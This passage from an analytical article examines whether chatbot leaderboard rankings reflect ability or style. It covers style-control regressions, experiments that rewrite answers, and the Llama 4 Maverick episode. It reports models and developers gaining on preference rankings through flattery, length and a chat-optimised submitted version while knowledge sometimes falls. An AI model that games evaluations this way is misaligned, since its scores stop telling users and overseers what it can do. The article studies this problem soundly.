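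The gain ranged from 15% higher odds in education to 64% in politics and government. For translation requests the estimate was −12%, with a margin of error that included zero. Code blocks raised the odds by 13% when users asked for code but lowered them by 6% when users asked for a piece of writing. A single coefficient for all questions therefore removes too much in some contests and too little in others.

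Bold text also had less effect in longer conversations. In the formatting-only regression, it raised the odds of winning by 30% when users voted after one question and by 7% when they had asked more. People who have seen several answers from each model may rely less on formatting. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different tastes or questions. Since 89% of the votes came after a single question, the ranking mostly reflects the conversations in which bold text had more effect.

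### RSI Arena and SEAL Showdown

Huang and colleagues' comparison is unusual because most of the models had the same origin. Ten AI agents each trained a chat assistant from the same untuned NVIDIA model. Visitors at a conference and online then compared the ten assistants with each other and with NVIDIA's own tuned version. Afterwards, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting.

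In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Before adjustment, NVIDIA's version led with 1,182 points and the best agent's assistant had 1,161. After adjustment for Arena's four features, they were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The adjustment reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten assistants by about 43%, from 365 points to 208. The worst assistant, which often gave very short answers, gained 91 points but stayed last.

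Huang and colleagues measured style in the same way as Chatbot Arena, so the coefficients are comparable:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero within two weeks. The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, and most margins of error are about ±0.2, so chance could explain much of the change. The questions and the models' answers had also changed. One can't simply use one leaderboard's coefficients to correct another.

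Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard inside a chat application, which occasionally asks users to compare an answer from their current model with one from another model. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, adjusted for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. These are the ranks of some of its 13 models under each adjustment:

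| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Adjustments can cancel out. OpenAI's o3 ranked 9th before any adjustment. It often returned plain text, so adjusting for formatting raised it to 5th, but adjusting for length or loading time lowered it, and adjusting for all three returned it to 9th.

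The ranking also depends heavily on which features are adjusted for. Adjusting for loading time alone lowered Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) from 2nd to 7th. Claude's "thinking" versions are slow because they reason at length before they answer. If that reasoning improves the answers, adjusting for loading time may take away credit for a real improvement.

From the ranks that LMSYS and Scale AI published, one can calculate how closely the orders before and after adjustment agree:

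| Leaderboard | Adjustment | Models | Correlation before and after | Example of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Length and formatting | 20 | 0.76 (ranks) | Grok-2-mini, 6th to 18th |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Length, formatting and loading time | 13 | 0.79 (ranks) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1st to 4th |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Formatting | 116 | 0.985 (ratings) | Mistral Small, 9th to 33rd |
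| Compar:IA, 2026 | All 13 features | 116 | 0.931 (ratings), 0.915 (ranks) | gpt-oss-120b, down 48 places |

The first two correlations are lower mainly because those lists contain only strong models with similar ratings, while Compar:IA's 116 models range from weak to strong. Chance in the votes explains little of the change in rankings, because the raw and adjusted ratings come from the same votes.

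### Habits that style control cannot detect

Style control can remove only what the regression measures. That is a serious limitation here, because of how the regression learns the coefficients.

The formula gives every model its own score, which absorbs whatever is the same in all the model's contests. If P always writes longer answers than Q and always beats it by the same margin, those contests can't show whether P wins because of length or ability. The evidence comes from contests in which the gap in length differs from the usual one. If P does better than usual when its answer is especially long, and worse when it is short, the coefficient for length goes up. The regression therefore estimates the effect of style from the variation among a model's own answers, then uses that estimate to adjust for the whole difference in style between models, including the part that never varies.

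Style control works reasonably well for length, which varies within every model's answers and is easy to count. It fails for a trait that nobody has measured. Suppose model P opens every reply with a compliment, which adds 0.3 to its log-odds against any rival. Model Q has the same ability as P, and their answers are equally long and equally formatted on average. P will win about 57% of their contests. Length and formatting can't explain this advantage, so the regression adds 52 points to P's score. When new questions arrive, P opens with the same compliment and gains the same 52 points, so its place in the ranking is stable for a reason unrelated to ability.

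Counting compliments wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If P always includes one and no other model does, the data on compliments are identical to the data on whether P took part, so giving 52 points to P and none to compliments fits the votes exactly as well as the reverse. The regression can separate the two only if P sometimes leaves the compliment out or other models sometimes include one.

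In the earlier formula, where a model's lasting score is A_i + S_i, style control subtracts an estimate of the part of S_i that comes from measured features. The rest of S_i stays in the adjusted rating along with ability, unless it correlates with a measured feature. The more consistently a model shows a feature of its house style, the less we can learn from its answers about how that feature affects its score.

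Zilinskas and colleagues also ran the regression on Compar:IA's votes without the models' scores. These coefficients reflected steady differences between models as well as variation among each model's answers, so comparing them with the original coefficients shows how much depends on the steady differences. The table gives the increase in the odds of winning per standard deviation.

| Feature | Without the models' scores | With the models' scores |
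|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | 32.3% | 16.8% |
| Bold | 29.1% | 11.0% |
| Average sentence length | 23.7% | 2.3% |

Models that write longer sentences win more often, but a given model gains almost nothing when its sentences are longer than usual, so controlling for sentence length hardly changes the ratings. We can't tell from the votes whether this small adjustment is enough. It is if the better models simply happen to write longer sentences. But if voters like those models' fluent, mature way of writing, of which long sentences are only one sign, the adjusted ratings still include the benefit of writing that way.

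Arena's first adjustment, which covered four features of length and formatting, left at least some of the reward for a cheerful manner in the ratings. *Sentiment Control* extends the adjustment to emoji and tone, using a language model to sort each conversation into one of five tones from very negative to very positive. With this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their lively style, dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

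Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes partly to users who ask the chatbot to make fun of them. In those cases the user wanted a harsh reply, so tone can be part of the content too.

The list of features that researchers could adjust for has no natural end. After tone, they could add humour, confidence, flattery, the choice of examples or a habit of ending with a question. A ranking that stays the same after adjustment for five features might still change after adjustment for a sixth.

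### When a longer answer is a better answer

Style control can also remove real differences in quality. Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview may prefer the longer answer because it covers more of what they need. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If voters prefer such answers for their reasoning, the regression may attribute that preference to length and lower the scores of the models that reason most thoroughly.

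*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports this objection for LLM judges. It divides a model's win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. In controlled experiments, length affected the judges' verdicts through the amount of information. Adjusting for length would then partly adjust for how much the answer tells the reader.

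Dubois and colleagues showed that adjusting for length can go badly wrong when length and quality vary together. They took GPT-4's answers and cut all but a few characters from most of them, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because nearly all the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A correction that makes the regression attribute less to length lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A milder version of the problem could arise in normal use. A model that gives a one-line refusal whenever a question is too hard will lose those comparisons, and the regression may partly attribute the losses to length.

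One case in RSI Arena is consistent with either explanation. The assistant trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished last in the first round, with a median answer length of only 61 tokens. In the second round, the median was 508. Its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below, although the adjustment was supposed to remove the effect of length. Its typical score on 12 capability benchmarks rose by only 4% of the gap between the untuned model and NVIDIA's version.

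People may have found the 61-token answers incomplete, so the longer ones may have been a real improvement that benchmarks with short, fixed answers couldn't detect. Or the adjustment may have been too small for such a large change in length. The agent had also rewritten the assistant's instructions, telling it never to refuse a harmless request. Across the ten assistants in the first round, the correlation between median answer length and rating was 0.78 before adjustment and still 0.72 afterwards.

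One might hope to settle the matter by comparing raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that have an answer key. If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with them. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven benchmarks. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results of many tests. These are the Spearman correlations with Compar:IA's rankings:

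| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

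Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. But the samples are small, and the margin of error for each change includes zero. The seven results also aren't independent, since the benchmarks share many models. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the data don't show which ranking measures capability better.

If the adjustment removes only bias that is unrelated to both ability and the adjusted rating, it should multiply the correlation with ability by 1/r, where r is the correlation between raw and adjusted ratings. On the votes used for this comparison, r is 0.967 for formatting alone, so the correlation with the Epoch index should rise from 0.717 to about 0.74. The margin of error for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so the test was too weak to detect an improvement of that size.

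For the full adjustment, r is 0.931, so if the adjustment removed only irrelevant bias, the correlation should rise by 0.05, to about 0.77. Instead it fell by 0.08, with a margin of error from −0.199 to +0.005. The calculation is rough, because it applies a formula for ratings to correlations between ranks, and only 38 of the 116 models have a score on the index. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with that assumption, and some of what the adjustment removed is probably correlated with ability.

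That could be because clear structure and varied vocabulary are part of a good answer. But it could also happen if voters' taste for them were entirely superficial, provided the most capable models are also the most polished. Bold text and a rich vocabulary would then be signs of a capable model without making any answer better. In Compar:IA's data, models that use more formatting have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 before the adjustment for formatting and 0.46 after.

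The benchmarks also don't cover the models for which the adjustment matters most. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so far on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, aren't among the 38 models with a matching score on the Epoch index. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see how much a model's place depends on the adjustment. They and LMSYS both call for randomised experiments that vary an answer's presentation but not its content, to test whether formatting itself wins votes.

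## Do verdicts follow content or style when the two are varied separately?

Style control can't show whether length itself wins votes, because a longer answer may also be a better one. To separate these effects, researchers can change an answer's style while keeping its content, then damage its content while keeping its style, and see which edit changes the verdict. In the experiments so far, LLM judges respond to both style and content, but the relative weight they give each varies widely between judges.

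### Four versions of one answer

Suppose someone asks whether their dog can eat grapes. It can't, because grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs. A researcher prepares four answers:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No. Grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs. If yours has eaten any, ring a vet. | Yes. Grapes are safe for dogs. If yours has eaten any, don't ring a vet. |
| Polished | Great question! The short answer is no: grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs. If yours has eaten any, please do ring a vet. | Great question! The short answer is yes: grapes are safe for dogs. If yours has eaten any, there's really no need to ring a vet. |

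The effect of content is the average score of the two correct answers minus the average score of the two wrong ones. The effect of style is the average of the polished answers minus the average of the plain ones. Here are three invented judges, scoring out of 10:

| Judge | Plain, correct | Polished, correct | Plain, wrong | Polished, wrong | Effect of content | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
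| Ada | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Cleo | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The evaluator behind a stable ranking should score roughly like Ada if general ability explains the ranking, and more like Ben if house style does. Cleo notices the error but gives both the plain correct answer and the polished wrong one a 6, so a little more polish would put the dangerous wrong answer ahead.

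The effects of content and style on verdicts both depend on how large a change the researcher makes. Telling someone that grapes are safe for dogs is a much worse error than getting a date wrong in a biography, and adding "Great question!" is a much smaller change of style than adding a string of insults. An experiment can show that one particular style change outweighs one error, but not that style outweighs content in general. For a leaderboard, the relevant changes are about as large as the differences between real models.

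### Feuer and colleagues' rewritten answers

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They also found that the ranking of models hardly changed when they replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's questions with questions from popular non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians. They inferred that LLM judges' scores depend only modestly on a question's subject. But averaging over many questions can stabilise a ranking under any kind of judge, so their rewriting experiment is better evidence.

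They started with the answers of their top-scoring model, a small Llama 3 model, and made four altered sets. For three of them, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers to be bland and repetitive, as concise as possible, or sarcastic and irritating, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims. For the fourth, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves. GPT-4o-mini then judged all the sets.

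| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

These figures are percentages of the original score, so a win rate of 40% would have fallen to about 35% with the factual errors and to less than 2% with the sarcasm.

The judge was clearly lenient about errors. But sarcasm is an extreme change, and hardly any model on a leaderboard is obnoxious to its users, while one wrong fact in a long answer is a fairly small change. The bland rewriting, probably the closest to an ordinary difference between chatbots, hurt answers less than the error did. The concise version is hard to classify as a change of style or content, because compressing an answer as far as possible is likely to remove useful explanation even if every factual claim survives.

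Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to score five qualities separately, along with their overall preference. Across models, the correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They concluded that judges give style far more weight than their instructions imply. The correlations alone can't establish this, because each judge produced all the scores, and a judge that favours an answer for its accuracy may also rate its style highly.

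Feuer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) say in their abstract that LLM-judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. But in their own comparison of eight strong models, Arena-Hard-Auto had correlations of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have answer keys. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was higher, at 0.81. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.51 correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

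Their comparison of models before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to produce the preferred kind, is more persuasive. The table shows how many points each score changed for three models.

| Model's earlier training data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
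| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The LLM judge's score for the Magpie model rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while the model's knowledge score fell. So a model can rise on a preference leaderboard while getting slightly worse at answering factual questions. The training may also have improved qualities that these tests don't measure, so style may not explain the whole gain.

Later work supports parts of this argument. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to medical cases with separate ratings of the same answers. Higher preference went with worse results on the safety-critical measures, for both short and long case descriptions, and the winning answers tended to be longer. But "do not correlate" is too strong as a general rule for preference rankings, since Compar:IA's ranking agreed fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

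*Not X, but When* (2026) tested a more realistic style change than sarcasm. Language models writing in Mandarin often deny one thing to assert another ("not X but Y"), even when nobody had suggested X. The researchers compared answers that kept this construction with versions that stated only Y. Where the context gave no reason for the correction, a Claude judge still preferred the answer that kept it 63% of the time, and a GPT judge did so 52% of the time. Neither judge's preference depended noticeably on whether the correction served a purpose.

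That is close to a pure reward for house style. If one model used the construction in every answer and its rival never did, a 63% win rate would give it a lead of about 92 rating points. The GPT judge's preference would give it a lead of only about 13, so the same habit could matter a lot on one leaderboard and very little on another.

### Judging scientific ideas

Feuer and colleagues changed either style or content, but never compared a plain good answer with a polished bad one. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, using scientific ideas, which can sound exciting even when they have little substance. They took 600 ideas from conference papers and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to make 15 versions of each.

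Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision or overconfident claims. Others changed the content by removing supporting substance (hollow), adding a logical weakness (flawed), or adding useful information (enriched). Mixed versions did both, for example by pairing flawed reasoning with a confident tone. Two annotators checked a sample of the style changes and found the scientific substance intact in about 93% of cases.

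LLM judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues summarised the scores with three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average size of the gap between a restyled version's score and an ordinary paraphrase's score. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better content gets the higher score.
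- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain prose scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive packaging.

Across four general-purpose judges, the index averaged 0.566 and the two rates averaged 0.504 and 0.554, but the judges differed widely. The table also shows the results with a correction that Ji and colleagues designed.

| Judge | Style bias, direct | Style bias, corrected | Better content scores higher, direct | Better content scores higher, corrected | Plain strong idea wins, direct | Plain strong idea wins, corrected |
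|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 80% | 89% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 14% | 57% | 12% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 46% | 88% | 57% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 62% | 69% | 63% | 83% |

(Each figure is an average over three conditions, in which the judge received no background literature, a fixed reading list for the field, or papers chosen for the idea.)

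Without the correction, Qwen3.5-4B chose the plain strong idea in 90% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in 12%. Equal scores count as failures, so Llama did not necessarily prefer the weak idea in the other 88%. A judge that gave every idea a 7 would have a perfect Style Bias Index of zero but fail both other tests. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this when it had a fixed reading list. Its index was 0.08, and its pass rate on both other tests was zero.

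The Style Bias Index counts some score changes that aren't bias. Of the five scores, clarity shifted the most, by 1.185 on average, but a judge should lower an idea's clarity score if the rewriting makes it wordy. The index also ignores the direction of each shift, so random variation in a judge's scores raises it.

The correction adds a second model that reads the idea before the judge does. It identifies the style, estimates how far the text is from neutral prose, and writes an instruction for the judge, such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. On average, the correction raised the Substance Recognition Rate from 0.504 to 0.759 and the Adversarial Win Rate from 0.554 to 0.899, but it lowered the Style Bias Index only from 0.566 to 0.501. For Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2, style bias increased. So the correction mainly helped judges spot weak content. The second model may partly have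 learned to recognise how the altered versions were made, which would be less useful on ordinary text. Simply prompting the judges to consider style had little effect on any of the three averages.

Ji and colleagues also measured how many places each version moved in a ranking compared with the plain version. The average shift was 2.1 places with direct judging, 2.6 when the prompt mentioned style and 2.8 with the correction. A larger shift isn't necessarily worse, because an idea that loses its substance should drop. Changes to rhetoric moved an idea 1.9 places on average, changes to content 2.9 and mixtures of the two 3.7. Only the rhetoric figure points to a style bias.

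In another test, they put all 600 ideas into the same style and ranked them again. The membership of the top five changed by 4.6% and that of the top 30 by 15.9%. An equal bonus for every idea wouldn't change the rankings, so these changes must come from styles that suited some ideas better than others, or from noise. All these rankings are of ideas, though, and an idea has no habitual writing style that carries over from one question to the next.

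### Noticing that a claim has changed

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used much smaller edits, often a few words in a single sentence. Their judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. For example, if the evidence supports saying that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin, a claim goes too far if it covers all river basins or changes "may improve" to "substantially improves". Changing the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses should not affect the verdict.

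Chen and colleagues measured invariance (S), the share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same, and sensitivity (R), the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. A good judge needs both, since a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Three human annotators, who didn't know which sentence was the original, decided whether each edit changed the claim. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that most annotators agreed had the intended effect.

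Across seven judges, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319. The table reports 1 − S instead of S to show how often each kind of edit changed the verdict.

| Judge | Verdict changed after a style edit | Verdict changed after a content edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 9% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9% | 25% |
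| GLM-4.7 Flash | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 9% |

Content edits changed the verdict nearly six times as often as style edits, and every judge changed its verdict more often for content than for style. This is the opposite of what the title *Style Outweighs Substance* suggests. Even so, about two-thirds of the meaningful changes did not change the verdict. The verdict changed for 38% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases, but for only 26% of those that made it more certain. Removing a hedge such as "may" had the least effect, changing the verdict only 21% of the time.

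The high invariance is partly a result of the method. The judges gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. The informative result is how low R was at that cut-off. The experiment also says nothing about a preference for length, since the annotators couldn't agree on whether the edits that added words had changed the claim, and Chen and colleagues left those edits out. The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones might notice more. (The abstract also reports that the two kinds of exaggeration respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the results section lists this as not measured.)

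The judges' low sensitivity could still let house style affect rankings, even though they mostly ignored these style edits. Suppose two leading models differ mainly in how carefully they qualify their claims. A judge that overlooks most missing qualifications will score the models about equally on content, so even a slight preference for one model's style could decide which one ranks higher.

### Human judges

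In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran the closest equivalent experiment with people. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, factual errors and language mistakes, and edited the answers where it hadn't followed the instructions. For a question about how to deal with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

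Four groups of evaluators compared the answers in pairs. There were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country (called "experts", though not in the subjects of the questions), and two LLM judges. Wu and Aji then calculated an Elo rating for each kind of answer, as if each came from a different model. These are five of the 12:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
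|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The first four rows vary accuracy and length independently. The crowd workers rated longer answers about 105 points higher on average, and correct answers only about 50 points higher. By these ratings, a long answer with major errors should beat a short correct one 58% of the time. Accuracy mattered more than length to the other three groups. It raised ratings by about 234 points among the graduates, compared with 97 for length. The corresponding increases were 504 and 269 for GPT-4, and 306 and 233 for Claude-1.

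GPT-4 rated the correct but ungrammatical answers 90 points below the fluent ones with major factual errors, while the graduates rated them 216 points above. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy alone, it rated the ungrammatical answers well ahead, so it could recognise the factual errors but gave them too little weight in its overall verdict. Asking the crowd workers separate questions didn't help much.

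Length is partly a matter of content here, because 100 words can hold more advice than 50. All four groups gave more credit for extra length when the answer was correct than when it had major errors. In the graduates' ratings, for example, the extra words added 133 points to a correct answer and 60 to one with major errors. We would expect this if the groups were partly rewarding the useful information in longer answers. The graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rough.

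Other experiments with people cover parts of the question. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how helpful people found them or in which they preferred. However, each participant used only one chatbot, so people weren't choosing between two answers side by side as leaderboard voters do. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) used the four-version design, with correct and incorrect answers in both neutral and warm styles, but it studied whether people relied on the answers or checked them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers preliminary evidence that training on human preference scores makes a model disproportionately assertive.

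People can recognise better content in some settings. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers who compared two pieces chose the one from the higher level 67% of the time. The prompts that lowered the quality may also have changed the presentation, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of content.

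There seems to be no equivalent experiment on a public leaderboard's voters. The crowd workers in 2023 were paid to compare answers to other people's questions, whereas Arena's visitors ask their own questions and may know more about the subject or care more about the answer. The randomised experiment on presentation that Zilinskas and colleagues called for would fill this gap.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

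In April 2025, Arena accidentally came close to running such an experiment. Meta had just released Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second on Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Arena had ranked an experimental version, whose answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoji, rather than the version people could download. With style control, the experimental version ranked fifth. When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

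Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, including the questions, answers and votes. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to its rules.

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, had given some indication of this by crediting the Arena score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Arena's rules at the time didn't specifically forbid customised models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He said early technical problems in the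 services running the models had caused the uneven quality that users were reporting.

Thirty places is a huge difference between two models with the same name, and many people took it as proof that style wins on Arena. It is suggestive, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The versions may have differed in more than style. Training a model to please people can also make it better at working out what they want or at explaining things.
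- Arena tested the versions at different times, so they faced different questions, voters and opponents.
- Ranks exaggerate the difference, since, as The Decoder points out, many of the models had nearly the same score.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so its measured length and formatting account for a small part of the gap. The rest could come from tone, which Arena's later adjustment for sentiment also penalised, or from better content. Researchers could test this by having both versions answer the same questions, rewriting each answer in the other version's style, and asking people to vote on all four answers.

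### From verdicts to rankings

Style can affect verdicts without changing the order of models much. If every model opens with a compliment, they all gain the same bonus and the ranking stays the same. A habit's effect on the ranking depends on both how much evaluators reward it and how much the models differ in it, but rewriting experiments usually measure only the reward.

The effect of style on a ranking also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Suppose the rating points models gain from style have a standard deviation of 8 and are unrelated to ability. In a table that includes both old, small models and the newest ones, ability might have a standard deviation of 100 points, so style would account for less than 1% of the variance in ratings (64 out of 10,064). Among the leading models, ability might have a standard deviation of only 6 points, and style would then account for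 64% of the variance (64 out of 100). Style could therefore determine which model ranks first while having almost no influence on the ranking as a whole.

The experiments show that style affects the verdicts of many LLM judges, and probably those of some people, but not that it determines the order of models on any real leaderboard. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of a single model, and Wu and Aji's 12 "models" were all GPT-4. Ji and colleagues ranked ideas, and Chen and colleagues didn't rank models at all. The Maverick episode involved a real leaderboard, but nobody controlled what differed between the two versions.

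A direct test would be to rewrite every model's answers in one common style and rank the models again with the same evaluator. If the order held, content would have to explain most of it. If the order changed much more than it does between two ordinary sets of questions, style would be the likely cause, provided the rewriting hadn't corrected mistakes or removed useful detail. Researchers could check for such changes by including some questions with an answer key and marking the answers before and after rewriting. They would also need to confirm that the models had become hard to tell apart, because Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing leaves much of a model's signature in place.

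## Does the ranking survive a change of evaluator?

A model's place on a leaderboard can depend on who judges it. LLM judges can produce nearly identical rankings when they mark answers against yes-or-no checklists, but on open-ended tasks their rankings can differ a lot from each other and from people's. Even close agreement is limited evidence of ability, because several judges may give higher scores to the same style.

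### Several abilities and several evaluators

Psychologists have faced a similar problem. Suppose people who call themselves sociable on a questionnaire also call themselves confident. The two traits may really go together, or some people may give themselves high marks for everything. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods, such as questionnaires and ratings by friends, and comparing the correlations among the results. Sociability on the questionnaire should correlate more strongly with friends' ratings of sociability than with confidence on the same questionnaire. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists this among Campbell and Fiske's criteria.

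On a leaderboard, the traits are abilities and the methods are evaluators. Imagine that Judge A and Judge B both rank the same models on tax advice and on poetry. These are the correlations between their rankings in two invented cases:

| Rankings compared | The task matters more | The judge matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, same judge, new questions | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same ability, different judges | 0.85 | 0.55 |
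| Different abilities, same judge | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Different abilities, different judges | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, Judge A's ranking for tax advice is much closer to its ranking for poetry than to Judge B's ranking for tax advice. Judge A seems to reward something that the models do in both tasks and that Judge B gives less weight. Changing only the questions wouldn't reveal this difference between the judges.

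These numbers come from splitting the variance between models in each ranking into parts that add up to 1. Of this, 0.50 is common to all the rankings and 0.05 is noise. The remaining 0.45 comes from skill at the particular task and the judge's own taste, which contribute 0.35 and 0.10 in the middle column and 0.05 and 0.40 in the right-hand column. The correlation between two rankings is the sum of the parts they share.

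The half that all the rankings share may come from general ability, since models that are good at one task are usually good at others. It may also come from a style that both judges like.

### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's idea to existing benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, based on what each benchmark's creators said it measured. They excluded eight benchmarks, four that barely separated the models and four whose rankings were distorted by answer-format problems. For every pair of the remaining 48, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two model rankings.

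Apart from summarisation, capability rankings generally agreed about as well across concepts as within them. For example, two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no better with each other than a reasoning benchmark did with a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly distinct abilities, the two reasoning benchmarks would agree better.

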